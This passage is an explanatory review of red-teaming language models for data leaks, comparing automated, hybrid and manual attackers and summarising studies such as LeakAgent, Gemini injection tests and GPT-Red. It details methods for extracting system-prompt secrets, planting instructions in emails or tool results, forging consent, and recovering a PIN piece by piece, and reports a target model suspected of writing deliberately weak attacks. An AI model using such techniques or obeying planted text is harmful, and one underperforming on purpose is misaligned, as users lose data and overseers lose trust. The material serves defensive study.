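# Automated, hybrid and manual red-teaming for information leaks in AI systems

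## Extraction failures and the three ways of testing for them

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does. In AI, most red-teamers test large language models, the programs behind chatbots and software agents, mainly by sending messages and studying the replies. Many look for harmful output, such as instructions for violence. Others test whether a system will reveal a confidential instruction, a customer's record or a passage of its training data to someone who has no right to it. A person, another AI or both together can write the attacking messages.

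Leaks are easy to find. A company that builds an assistant on a language model usually writes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Users do not normally see it, and some developers have put passwords and access keys there. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) set out to test 363 models. They placed a random 16-character code in each system prompt with an order never to reveal it, then used an AI attacker, steered by a researcher, to try to extract it. The attacker succeeded with 296 models and failed with 50. The team discarded the other 17 because it could not test them with text. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, this year's list from the security project OWASP (2026) ranks the disclosure of sensitive information second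 and has a separate entry for "hidden context exposure".

### What counts as an extraction failure

An extraction failure occurs when a tested system discloses information that it should have protected from the person or program asking. For example, a clinic's AI booking assistant might hold a patient's diagnosis and six-digit PIN but be allowed to tell callers only the opening hours and free slots. The assistant has failed if a caller learns the diagnosis from it, but there is no failure if the patient's doctor reads the same diagnosis in the clinic's records, because the doctor is allowed to see it.

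The diagnosis could leak from three places. The simplest is the assistant's instructions or an earlier part of the conversation. A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's messages and any documents it looks up as one stream of text. Labels mark which part came from whom, but as Serpa and colleagues explain, the labels are conventions. Models are trained to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, but nothing in the architecture enforces that ranking. The protected text is part of the model's input every time it writes a reply, and only a trained tendency and any filters the developer has added keep that text out of the reply. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on AI, cites research in which a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of the prompts for certain pairings of model and dataset.

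A more careful clinic would keep the diagnosis out of the instructions and let the assistant fetch it from a database when a task requires it. An AI system that can use tools such as databases, email or calendars is called an agent, and it can leak the data its tools can reach even when nobody attacks it. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, a joint exercise of the Singapore and Korea AI safety institutes, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) ran three agents through 12 routine tasks, such as onboarding a new employee or handling a refund. None of the agents was fully correct and fully safe across all the scenarios. Agents often completed a task but mishandled data along the way, by opening records they did not need or sending information to the wrong recipient. Baek and colleagues found no settled taxonomy of such failures and proposed five categories: failing to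 recognise sensitive data, misjudging the audience, breaking an explicit policy, using more data than the task needs, and straying into systems outside the task. Red-teamers look for the same failures while deliberately trying to cause them.

The remaining source is text that the model memorised in training. Language models learn by predicting how a text continues, and they sometimes memorise passages word for word. Prompting a model with the start of such a passage can make it output the rest, including any email addresses and phone numbers. NIST notes that these attacks work better the more the attacker already knows. The clinic's patient would be exposed in this way only if the model's training data included patient records. These leaks are hard to verify because a model can generate a plausible but fake phone number or attach a real one to the wrong person. Some researchers therefore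 plant canaries (made-up strings that are easy to recognise) in the training data and then try to extract them.

Getting a model to reveal harmful know-how, such as a recipe for a weapon, is a different problem from stealing its weights, the learned numbers that make it work.

### Target, attacker, judge and threat model

The target is the AI system under test, including its instructions, tools and filters. Changing a model's system prompt or adding a filter to its replies makes it a different target. The 296 leaks therefore show how those models behaved in one set-up, and Serpa and colleagues warn against using them to predict how any product built on the same models will behave. The attacker is the person or AI model that tries to make the target disclose protected information.

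The judge, which can be a rule, a model or a person, determines whether a disclosure has occurred. For the 16-character codes, the judge was a rule that counted an attack as successful if the exact code appeared in a reply. This rule requires no interpretation, and a random string of that length will not appear by chance. However, it doesn't count half the code, or the whole code in some encoding, as a leak. A diagnosis is harder to judge by rule, since the assistant can reveal it without using the word. Baek and colleagues gave a judging model narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether any API key (a password for software) appeared in any email. The model inspected the agent's tool calls as well as its final answer, because an agent can put a password in an email and tell the user only that the email was sent. They also marked a question "not applicable" when the agent never reached the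 step where it could have leaked, because otherwise an incompetent agent would look safe.

Success is still easier to judge in tests for leaks than in tests for harmful output. For harmful output, *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) cites a survey that found no consensus on how to judge success. With leaks, the output is often proof enough. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), which describes an automated tester for agents, points out that an actual key in a reply is strong evidence by itself.

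Before testing, the tester needs a threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to know, have access to and be allowed to do. Leak tests usually assume query access, meaning the attacker can send messages to the target and read its replies. NIST distinguishes services that return only text from those that also return the probabilities behind it, which give an attacker more information. The caller in the clinic example receives only text.

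Many attacks on language models use prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions over those of its developer or user. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the conversation. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants it in something the model will read later, such as a web page or an email. At the clinic, that could be the comments box of a booking form, which the assistant reads while serving somebody else. Serpa and colleagues list a real case from 2024 in which a message planted in a public Slack channel made Slack's AI assistant leak data from a victim's private channels. The distinction depends only on how the text reaches the model, so a caller who wraps a request in a story or a foreign language is still attacking directly.

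Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats this rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which is defined only for a given threat model and definition of success. Two rates are comparable if they estimate comparable quantities and if the judges used to score the attacks measure those quantities well. Testers also need to define what counts as one attack. If each message has an independent 1% chance of working, the success rate is 1% when every message counts as an attack, but about 63% when a session of 100 messages counts as one.

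One leaked code proves that the model can leak under those conditions, but a test with no leaks shows only that the model withstood the techniques the attacker tried. Others may still work, so a clean result from a weak attacker is almost no evidence that the model is secure.

### The loop behind every attack

Attackers of all kinds follow much the same cycle, which *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) breaks into four steps. The attacker proposes a message, scores the reply, selects the attempts worth keeping, and updates the approach before proposing again. A human attacker may do this without naming the steps, but somebody has to specify each one for a program.

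*LeakAgent* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a full specification. The goal is to find the message *p* that maximises *M*(*d*, *u*), where *d* is the protected text, *u* is the target's reply to *p*, and *M* measures the word-level similarity between *d* and *u*. A small language model proposes messages, and a training algorithm adjusts that model to make high-scoring messages more likely.

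A graded score is important because almost every message fails early in training. With a simple yes or no, those failures would all score zero, so the attacker could not tell a near miss from a flat refusal and would have to search at random. But a graded score of this kind requires the secret itself, which a real caller does not have. Nie and colleagues therefore train on 88 system prompts that they hold, then try the best resulting messages on 58 others.

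Human testers read the responses and grade how much each one reveals. They learn more from a refusal that mentions the protected topic than from one that doesn't. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) notes that multi-turn conversations let attackers interpret earlier results and revise later queries.

### Who does what in each mode

In the automated mode, an AI model or search program writes every attacking message, with no human action during the run. In the manual mode, a person writes every attacking message. In the hybrid mode, an AI and a person share the attack within one test through review, direction or takeover. In a takeover, the person replaces the AI partway through a conversation and writes the messages that follow.

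| Step | Automated | Hybrid | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | A model or search program writes each message | The AI writes; the person may approve, steer, or take over and write | A person writes each message |
| Score | A rule or judging model rates the reply | A rule or model rates it, and the person may read it too | The person reads the reply, often with an automatic check |
| Select | The program keeps the best-scoring attempts | The AI ranks attempts; the person can overrule it | The person decides which line to pursue |
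| Update | The program changes its weights, its pool of candidates or its next prompt | The AI revises, or the person redirects it | The person changes strategy |

The modes differ in who writes the messages, and who judges them is a separate choice. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition in which more than 500 participants typed attacks into a web page and watched the target agent's reasoning and tool calls as it responded. A program decided whether each attack had worked, and human judges reviewed only appeals. The test was still manual because people wrote every attack.

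Hybrid tests are more varied. In their survey of the field, *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) describe a light form in which a model generates attacks and people pick out the relevant ones or discard those unlikely to succeed. The search for the 16-character codes involved more human direction. A researcher used a chat window to steer the attacker, a coding agent running the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, asking it at one point to study the literature and at another to work through the most resistant models one at a time. Between those requests, the researcher left the agent to run alone for about five and a half hours, and it extracted the code from 59 more models. That stretch was automated by the definitions above, so a single campaign can include more than one mode.

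A short attempt to extract a patient's diagnosis from the clinic's assistant shows how the modes can give different results. Suppose an AI attacker asks for the diagnosis outright, and the assistant refuses. The attacker tries again in another language, then by pretending to be a colleague, and the assistant refuses both times. In its fourth message, the attacker asks to move the patient's appointment. The assistant declines to discuss the patient but adds that the diabetes nurse has free slots on Thursday.

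In the automated mode, a rule checks that reply for the PIN and for the record's exact wording of the diagnosis, "type 2 diabetes mellitus". It finds neither and scores the reply as a failed extraction. The attacker abandons the line about appointments, and the run ends without logging a leak.

A person writing the same four messages would probably notice the mention of the nurse. The person asks one more question about what the visit is for, and the assistant confirms the diagnosis.

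In the hybrid mode, the AI writes the first four messages while a person follows the conversation. The person notices the nurse, takes over, and writes the fifth message. The assistant confirms the diagnosis here too.

The example favours the human tester, but it would be easy to build one that didn't. If a judging model had replaced the rule, it might well have caught the nurse. A tired tester on the two-hundredth transcript might have missed her, and no human tester will try ten thousand variations on the request for the PIN.

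Which mode finds more failures is therefore disputed. Purpura and colleagues summarize the positions as of early 2025: human experts devise creative attacks but are expensive, crowds of paid testers tend to fall back on templates, and automated attackers are cheap. Attacking models have improved a great deal since then, but new comparisons are rarer than new attacks. Serpa and colleagues ran a broad campaign but left the comparison of human and AI attackers out of its scope.

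The other dispute is over how to report a success when a person takes over a conversation from the AI attacker. Everyone agrees that the clinic has a leak to fix, whoever typed the last message. But suppose the testers run 20 conversations with the AI attacker, a person takes over in one of them, and only that one yields the diagnosis. The 5% success rate does not describe the AI attacker, which obtained no confirmed diagnosis on its own, or the person, who wrote messages in only one conversation and chose it because it already looked promising.

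## The case for automated attackers

*The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) traces automated red-teaming to Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), who used one language model to write test questions for another and found data leaks, among other failures. They tried plain prompting, learning from examples, and reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each attempt and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

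Supporters of automated red-teaming point out that an AI attacker can send far more messages than a person, repeat a test under the same conditions, and attack a new model as soon as it is ready. They also expect the attacker to improve as its developers use more computing power, and a team of human testers is hard to improve in this way.

### Why Google automated its tests of Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for automated attacks on experience at Google DeepMind. The team found its first successful attacks on Gemini by hand but could not scale that work up, for two main reasons. Gemini's replies vary from run to run, so a tester cannot tell from one success whether an attack works once in a hundred tries or nearly always. New versions of the model also kept arriving, and the team had to repeat its tests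 on each one.

In their tests, a user asks Gemini to summarise the latest email or a calendar invitation in which the attacker has planted text. The text is meant to make Gemini send the attacker a passport number, a social security number or a password-reset token from earlier in the conversation. The attacker knows neither the secret nor the conversation, so the same text has to work on many users. A program counts an attack as successful only if Gemini calls the email or calendar function and includes the secret in the call.

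Three automated attackers searched for such texts. In the first, one model proposes a text and a second suggests improvements, guided by the probability that Gemini will comply. The second attacker adds random fragments to a plain request and keeps those that raise this probability. The third, adapted from a method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning, uses only Gemini's output. It builds a tree of variants and keeps those whose results come closest to the intended function call. In every scenario, at least one of the three found a text that worked on more than 70% of 500 test conversations against a version of Gemini 2.0 with no defences. Finding a highly successful text cost less than $10.

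The best argument for automation in this work comes from repeating the attacks after a model update. Google trained Gemini 2.5 to resist attacks of this kind, then tested it on 1,799 prompts containing attacks built against Gemini 2.0. The success rate fell from 92% to 18%. The team then ran the automated attackers against Gemini 2.5 itself. The tree method succeeded in 94.6% of conversations in the calendar scenario, against 100% for the older model, and in 53.6% in the email scenario, down from 99.8%. Shi and colleagues write that without this second round they would have thought Gemini 2.5 more robust than it was. Human testers could also develop new attacks after every update, but they would need time to do so.

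These rates describe the core model without the extra safeguards in Google's products. A fresh search for attacks is not always a better test than reusing old ones. The team also tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0 against three attackers, for a total of 24 pairings. Attacks tuned to the defended model did at least as well as the old ones in 16 pairings and worse in the other eight. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences make the feedback too noisy to guide a search but leave the model open to attack. A search that finds nothing may therefore have missed a weakness that an old attack would still exploit, so it makes sense to run both.

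### Training an attacker to extract text

Google's attackers search for a text that works. A developer can also train the attacker itself, so what it learns on one set of secrets carries over to others. Nie and colleagues trained LeakAgent, the attacker that learns from a graded score, this way.

The attacker is a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, which was small even at the time. In each round it receives the same short instruction and writes a message of 15 to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). A program then scores the target's reply.

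Much depends on the score. Suppose the clinic's system prompt contains the line "Tell callers only the opening hours and free slots", which is nine words long. The program counts how many words it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the reply into that line:

- A reply of "We open at nine and close at five today" needs nine changes. The assistant is obeying the line, and has not disclosed it.
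- A reply of "Tell callers only the opening hours" needs three.
- A reply that recites the whole line after a long greeting needs none, because the program slides a nine-word window along the reply and keeps the best match.

Nie and colleagues rejected the usual measures of similarity in meaning because those would give the first reply a high score, as it is also about opening hours. They convert the count into a similarity *S* between 0 and 1, and the reward is

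*R* = 0.9 *S* + 0.1 *L*,

where *L* is larger the closer the reply is in length to the protected text. A reply with part of the secret therefore earns part of the reward.

Two other techniques keep the attacker from repeating itself. It samples the first few tokens of each message with much more randomness than the rest, so it tries many different openings. It also receives a bonus of 0.2 for a message unlike those that have already scored above 0.9. Without the bonus, the average similarity score in one test fell by about 10%.

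Against GPT-4o, LeakAgent's five best messages reached an average similarity of 0.745 on the 58 system prompts kept for testing, compared with 0.471 for 11 prompts that human red-teamers had written earlier. According to the paper's text, LeakAgent did best on all six target models, but in the results table a rival program, PromptFuzz, is slightly ahead on Llama 3.1 70B (0.795 against 0.784).

The team also tried the messages on 12 popular apps in OpenAI's GPT Store. LeakAgent's messages extracted something from all 12, and the human-written prompts from nine. When the team put a filter called PromptGuard in front of the apps, LeakAgent's messages still worked on all 12, but the human-written prompts worked on none. Nie and colleagues suspect that the filter's training data included these older prompts or similar ones. The judging was looser in this test because nobody outside the companies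 knew the real system prompts. Outside researchers instead decided whether each extracted text was related to its app.

Neither test shows that LeakAgent beats a person. The 11 prompts were a fixed list, and no human tester read the refusals and tried something else. The targets were also models from 2024 or earlier that their developers have since replaced.

Memorised training text is harder to extract than a system prompt, because the attacker does not know which of many millions of passages the model has memorised. Nie and colleagues split the problem into two stages. In the first, the attacker looks for passages that the target tends to repeat, and earns a reward when a reply matches part of any passage in a searchable copy of the training data. In the second, the attacker concentrates on one of these passages and uses the graded score to recover as much of it as possible. The average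 reward rose from under 0.2 to about 0.7 during the second stage.

The target was OLMo, a model whose developers have published its training data. Each method could send 20,000 messages, and LeakAgent's allowance included those it used in training. The results are the share of replies that matched training text:

| Method | Matching replies |
|---|---|
| Fixed prompt asking for endless repetition | 0.04% |
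| Fixed prompt made of end-of-text markers | 0.1% |
| LeakAgent after stage one | 0.2% |
| LeakAgent after both stages | 5.9% |

The improvement is large, with roughly 1,180 matching replies compared with 20 for the better fixed prompt. But the figure counts every matching reply, even when several contain the same passage, and the second stage deliberately returns to passages already found. Nie and colleagues say all the methods recovered only a tiny part of the training data. They also report that some training runs failed because of an unlucky random starting point, so a tester who gets no leaks from a single run should try again before drawing a conclusion.

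### Searching for ways to steer a conversation

LeakAgent relies on single messages. The clinic's diagnosis came out over several turns, and to find leaks of that kind, a program has to plan a conversation. Zhang and Yang (2025) built such a program in *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*. They searched for better instructions for the attacker and left its weights unchanged.

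Each simulation has three AI agents. One shares sensitive information with a second, the target, which has instructions to protect privacy. The third, the attacker, tries to get the information from the target through mock versions of Gmail, Facebook, Messenger and Notion. Another model checks whether any of the target's actions contain the sensitive information. It agreed with human annotators on 98.5% of 200 sampled actions.

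Zhang and Yang score both whether a secret leaks and how soon. If the target leaks an item in its *l*-th action, the item scores 1 − log *l* / log(*l* + 1), which is 1 for the first action, about 0.37 for the second and about 0.21 for the third. Items that never leak score 0. The average score is the "leak velocity".

With plain instructions, the leak velocity over 100 scenarios was 31.2%. Using a stronger model as the attacker barely changed this (33.0%), while using a stronger model as the target nearly halved it (16.5%). Zhang and Yang conclude that a stronger model does not become a good attacker by itself, and that a person or a program has to find a strategy for it.

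Their search runs 30 threads at once, each starting from a different set of instructions for the attacker:

1. Each thread runs one simulated conversation.
2. The program takes the most promising instructions and tests them in 10 more conversations, since a single success could be luck.
3. A reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the transcripts with the most leakage, works out what helped, and rewrites each thread's instructions.
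4. If the best instructions of this step beat all earlier ones, every thread gets to see the transcripts behind the new record.

The program repeats this 10 times, for about 400 conversations per scenario. Zhang and Yang got better results by sharing only new records than by sharing the best transcripts at every step, which made the threads more alike.

They then used a similar search to improve the target's instructions, and alternated between the two. They started from five scenarios that leaked very little:

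| Stage | What changed | Leak velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The attacker simply asks | 3.4% |
| First attack search | The attacker claims to have consent and invents an emergency | 76.0% |
| First defence search | The target asks the person concerned to confirm | 2.5% |
| Second attack search | The attacker sends a fake confirmation in that person's name | 42.2% |
| Second defence search | The target checks who sent each message | 7.1% |

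A third attack search found nothing much better.

An automated search can find attacks that a human tester might not bother to try, such as the fake confirmation. The attacker sent it from its own account, under its own address, and Zhang and Yang remark that this would never fool a person. The search still found it because it kept whatever worked.

The attacks were less effective in new scenarios and against a stronger target. Adapted to the 100 other scenarios, the second round of attacks reached a leak velocity of 17.6% against the first improved defence, or 32.4% when the adapting model could learn from the most successful examples. Leak velocity in the five original scenarios was only 6.8% when the attacker stayed the same but the target was the stronger GPT-4.1. Zhang and Yang also ran a trial outside the simulation, in which GPT-5.1 operated a real Outlook account through a browser.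 The fake confirmation obtained a mental-health diagnosis in three of five attempts. Five attempts are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the weakness was not limited to the mock apps.

### Whether more attackers help

If 30 threads find better attacks than one, several attackers working together in the same conversation might also do better than one. Farajidizaji, Raina and colleagues tested this in November in *SwarmLeak* (2026). They wrote 24 scenarios set in workplace group chats in healthcare, law, finance and software engineering. The target can look up a record with five protected fields, such as a patient's name and date of birth, and has an explicit policy against posting them in the chat. The attackers pose as coworkers.

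The experiment compares a single attacker with a group of four that share a private channel. Another model chooses which of the four speaks next. Both conditions use GLM 5.2 as the attacking model and the same seven strategies, such as creating time pressure or presenting the disclosure as part of a routine handover. Each conversation has a budget of 200,000 tokens, which includes the group's private planning. Each of the five targets had 336 conversations, half with one attacker and half with four.

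| Target | Any leak, one attacker | Any leak, four attackers | Fields leaked, one attacker | Fields leaked, four attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 99.4% | 98.2% | 85.4% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.8% | 95.2% | 91.9% | 74.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 58.9% | 44.6% | 37.7% | 24.6% |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.6% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The group did no better than the single attacker on any target, and it did clearly worse on GPT-OSS. Results depended far more on the target than on the number of attackers. Extra computing power therefore does not automatically help, and a tester who uses it for coordination may get less from it. Farajidizaji and colleagues tested only one group design, with one attacking model and the same strategy for all four attackers. A group with divided roles or a larger budget might do better. Every conversation stopped at the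 first leak, so the last two columns show how much information leaked in one reply.

The method Farajidizaji and colleagues used matters as much to the case for automation as their result. They varied one thing at a time across 1,680 conversations, using a program that started each one afresh. Human testers would find this hard, because they learn from attacking a scenario and cannot attack it again as newcomers.

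The results for GLM 5.2 also show why it helps to make many attempts. The model leaked once in 168 conversations with a single attacker. A person who tried 20 conversations would most likely have seen no leak and might have called the model safe. If each attempt is independent and succeeds at that rate, an attacker has an even chance of a leak after about 116 attempts, which a program can make in an afternoon. Farajidizaji and colleagues point out that even Muse Glimmer, which did not leak in 336 conversations, could have a true leak rate of about 1%.

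### Whether an attacker can tell why it failed

Sceptics of automated attackers say that a program can try thousands of messages without understanding why any of them failed, whereas a person can see what to change from one refusal. This objection has some merit, because failures that look the same from outside can each call for a different next step. An agent may ignore a planted instruction because it detected the attack, because a tool returned an error, or because it never opened the file.

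Kang and colleagues tested a remedy in October 2026. They split the attacker's work into two jobs, diagnosing the last failure and writing the next attack, and varied which model did each. Usually, models outside the target do both jobs, working from a record of what happened. Alternatively, the tester asks the target, in the same session, to explain where the attack failed and what blocked it. The target can still use its instructions, its tool results and sometimes its own reasoning.

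The tests used a benchmark of simulated work in telecoms, customer management, office workflows and coding, where a program checks whether the attacker achieved its goal. The goals included leaks of credentials and personal data along with fraud and other harms. Each comparison used the same model for each job, so the differences come from what the model could see and what it was asked to do.

| Who diagnoses the failure | Who writes the next attack | Success rate |
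|---|---|---|
| Outside model | Outside model | 57.3% |
| Target | Outside model | 63.2% |
| Target | Target | 46.2% |

The target's own diagnosis raised the success rate by 5.9 percentage points overall. The gain was larger for indirect prompt injection (7.4 points) than for direct attacks (2.9), which would fit with planted attacks failing in ways that are harder to see from outside. In a separate test, Kang and colleagues removed the target's reasoning from the session before asking for the diagnosis, and the success rate fell by 6 to 17 points, so much of the useful insight was evidently in that reasoning.

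The gains were uneven. In the telecoms scenarios, the success rate of attacks that used planted text to obtain a phone number rose from 50% to 100% against GPT-5.1 in one agent framework, but fell from 100% to 90% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Results for single categories like these are based on few cases.

When the target also had to write the next attack, the share of tasks in which it refused rose from 13.9% to 47.8%. Refusals do not explain the whole drop in attack success. In one set-up, GPT-5.1 refused only 3.6% of the time, yet success in direct attacks still fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. Kang and colleagues think the target may have deliberately written weak attacks, but they say they cannot observe a motive.

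This is only a partial answer to the sceptics. A company testing its own agent can question the session that resisted an attack and read its reasoning, but a caller to the clinic cannot. Success with this method is therefore better evidence of which weaknesses exist than of how easily a stranger would find them. A developer who wants to fix leaks usually cares most about which weaknesses exist.

### GPT-Red

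The most ambitious automated attacker so far is GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026. OpenAI's reasons for building it are much the same as Google's. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes human red-teaming as essential but slow to design and run, and adds that people cannot produce enough varied attacks to train a model on.

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe the method. They started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained it by self-play, in which an attacker and its targets improve against each other. A round of self-play goes as follows:

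1. The system picks a task, a target model and a malicious goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside address. It also picks the place where the attack will go, usually the result of a tool call.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the target, revises it and eventually submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks decide whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns nothing.
4. The system inserts a valid attack into the task, and the target carries on from there.
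5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the target does what the attacker wanted. The target earns one for resisting and for finishing the user's original task, so it gains nothing by refusing everything.
6. Training adjusts both models.

In step 2, GPT-Red writes its attack to a file and sends it to the target through a querying tool. The tool returns a record of what the target did, feedback from judging models, and often the probabilities the target assigned to its words. GPT-Red can then edit the file and try again, or write a program that tests many variants at once. Wallace and colleagues tested this approach with an ordinary model as the attacker. Learning from each attempt before making the next worked better than making the same number of independent attempts, and the advantage was clearest when the attacker could make many queries.

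GPT-Red learned to find a secret four-digit PIN by *n*-ary search, which repeatedly divides the remaining possibilities into groups and identifies the group that contains the value. The clinic's six-digit PIN has a million possible values. If an answer reveals which of ten equal groups contains it, 100,000 remain, and six such answers are enough to identify it. A rule that checks each reply for the whole PIN might never be triggered.

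A program in training will exploit any gap in its rules, including the scoring rule, so without validity checks GPT-Red could have learned to win in ways no real attacker could use. The checks allow it to change a single tool result or a few unimportant files, much as a real attacker might control one web page or one email, but not to rewrite the user's instructions or alter how a tool works. Ordinary code and judging models enforce these limits, and sometimes also limits on the attack's length and format.

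An older objection to automated attackers is that they settle on one kind of attack. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that such attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that did not work. In early experiments, Wallace and colleagues also found that an attacker trained against a single target often narrowed to one kind of attack. They then trained it against many targets that were robust in different ways, so that no single attack would beat them all and the attacker had to probe each target for its particular weakness.

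To see whether this worked, they trained an early version of the attacker against nine fixed targets, then replayed the attacks it found for each target against the other eight. Many did not transfer, which suggests that the attacker tailored its attacks to each target. This is decent evidence that it used several strategies, but it does not show that those strategies cover most of what a person might think of.

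Self-play produced at least one kind of attack that the team had not seen before. In this attack, the planted text imitates the target's private reasoning, and the target acts on it as if the reasoning were its own. Another research group found the same weakness at about the same time. According to OpenAI, these attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1.

Training also improved the attacker, and later versions were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking any given version of the target. Wallace and colleagues call the full run the largest safety training run ever documented. It used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses on reinforcement learning for one of its recent main models, so few other organisations could afford to repeat it.

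To test GPT-Red on leaks, OpenAI had it attack a version of its coding agent, Codex, that ran on GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-Red had to make the agent send out sensitive data in ten tasks it had not seen in training. It could choose which task to work on next and apply what it learned from one task to another. OpenAI ran GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 three times each, with the same tools. Both made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red solved harder tasks and used fewer tokens for the progress it made. Since GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5, the difference is a fair measure of what the training added, at least on these ten tasks.

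GPT-Red has also attacked an AI agent in daily use, which runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After developing its attacks in a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut a price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. No secrets leaked, but the test showed that such attacks can work on the live system.

### GPT-Red against human attackers

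OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human attackers at indirect prompt injection against GPT-5.1, in scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human attackers in 13%.

The human attacks came from a public competition in late 2025. OpenAI rebuilt the competition's scenarios on its own systems and replaced the human-written attacks with new ones written by its models. The people had finished months before GPT-Red started, and they worked under different conditions. The goals were also broader than leaks, so the 84% is not a rate of extraction failures.

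GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human attackers when it had to write a single attack without testing it. It did much better with a tool for querying the target, and GPT-Red, which had the same tool and special training, did better still. Part of the automated attackers' lead over people therefore comes from testing attacks on the target, and a fairer comparison would give people the same opportunity. Even so, a program can test attacks around the clock, and its supporters would reasonably count that as a strength.

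OpenAI now uses GPT-Red to prepare each new model. Wallace and colleagues say that earlier versions contributed to the training of every main model since GPT-5.2 (the company's announcement says GPT-5.3). In the competition's scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6, the first model trained with the finished version. One would expect a low rate from a model trained on GPT-Red's attacks, and the result is weaker evidence of how the model would resist attackers that use other methods. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human-written attacks from the competition, but those were old texts that nobody had adapted to it. Google's experience with Gemini 2.5 is a reason to be careful with such results.

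Wallace and colleagues note that people may find new scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. Less than a year earlier, human attackers had beaten automated search in the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran. GPT-Red has also had less training on attacks that take several turns of conversation, like the one the caller used to obtain the diagnosis in the clinic example.

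## The case for manual testing

OpenAI's GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over several exchanges and has limited reach with attacks that use images, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026). OpenAI still leaves both largely to human testers and said they would keep covering them.

Better training could close those gaps, but supporters of manual testing think people also have advantages that will last longer. A person can tell what a reply reveals in its context, and can try an approach that no scoring rule would have rewarded. People also notice failures that nobody told them to look for. Since many real attackers are people typing into a chat window, human testers are a natural stand-in for them.

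Human testers can notice failures that nobody specified in advance. Suppose a tester asks the clinic's assistant for a patient's diagnosis, and the assistant replies that it cannot discuss her treatment with anyone else. A rule that checks for the diagnosis and the PIN would not flag this reply, but the assistant has confirmed that she is a patient there, which the caller had no right to know. A human tester may well spot this, while an automated test will count it only if the judge's instructions are broad enough to cover it. In a real case of an unexpected failure, people testing GPT-4o's speech features found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice.

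### How human testers work

In December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023). They started with the people most active in online discussions and asked each one to suggest others. The group included research scientists, a penetration tester (someone companies hire to break into their systems), an artist and a person who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Most attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun.

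Few participants followed a plan. Apart from the professionals, most spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack and relied on intuition and trial and error. One described making "snap judgments" about which techniques would work. Another would think of a question and then spend an hour or two trying variations on it. Inie and colleagues liken this to what the philosopher Donald Schön called reflection-in-action, in which practitioners work out their approach while carrying it out.

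A common technique was escalation, where the tester starts with a harmless request and asks for slightly more at each turn. This persistence matters more when testing for leaks than for offensive language. If someone goads a chatbot for twenty turns until it writes something toxic, only the person who wanted the text reads it, but a password revealed on the twentieth turn is still compromised.

One participant wrote a system prompt with an order never to reveal the answer, then attacked it, a method testers still rely on to check for leaks. Because the participant knew the instructions and the answer, they could tell whether an attack had really worked.

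Participants borrowed many ideas from each other through Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack, where professional red-teamers had a private group. Inie and colleagues sorted what participants told them into 12 strategies and 35 techniques. Individual prompts rarely worked for long, because developers saw them online too and blocked them, but the strategies behind them tended to keep working. One participant predicted that attacks exploiting real ambiguity about what a model should say would work for longer than those that tell it to ignore its instructions. The clinic example fits this, since the attacker got furthest with an ordinary request to move an appointment.

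Inie and colleagues argue that red-teaming depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain from practice and find hard to write down, and that automation loses part of it. Their interviews are good evidence of how people worked, but they cannot show whether people find more leaks than programs do, which the study did not set out to measure. The researchers also defined red-teaming as a manual activity and recruited people who were enthusiastic about it.

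The argument about tacit knowledge has probably weakened since then, because the participants published many of their tricks and an AI attacker can now read them. The one that searched for the 16-character codes did so when its operator told it to study the literature.

Most interview participants had no system for recording their prompts or the replies, and many thought they should have one. This is a practical weakness because testers who don't record failed attempts can still report a leak, but they can't calculate a success rate.

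### Multi-turn attacks in 2024

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) measured how well experienced testers could jailbreak models, or get around their safety training, in conversation. The testers worked with the data company Scale AI, and most had already tested at least three leading models before their release.

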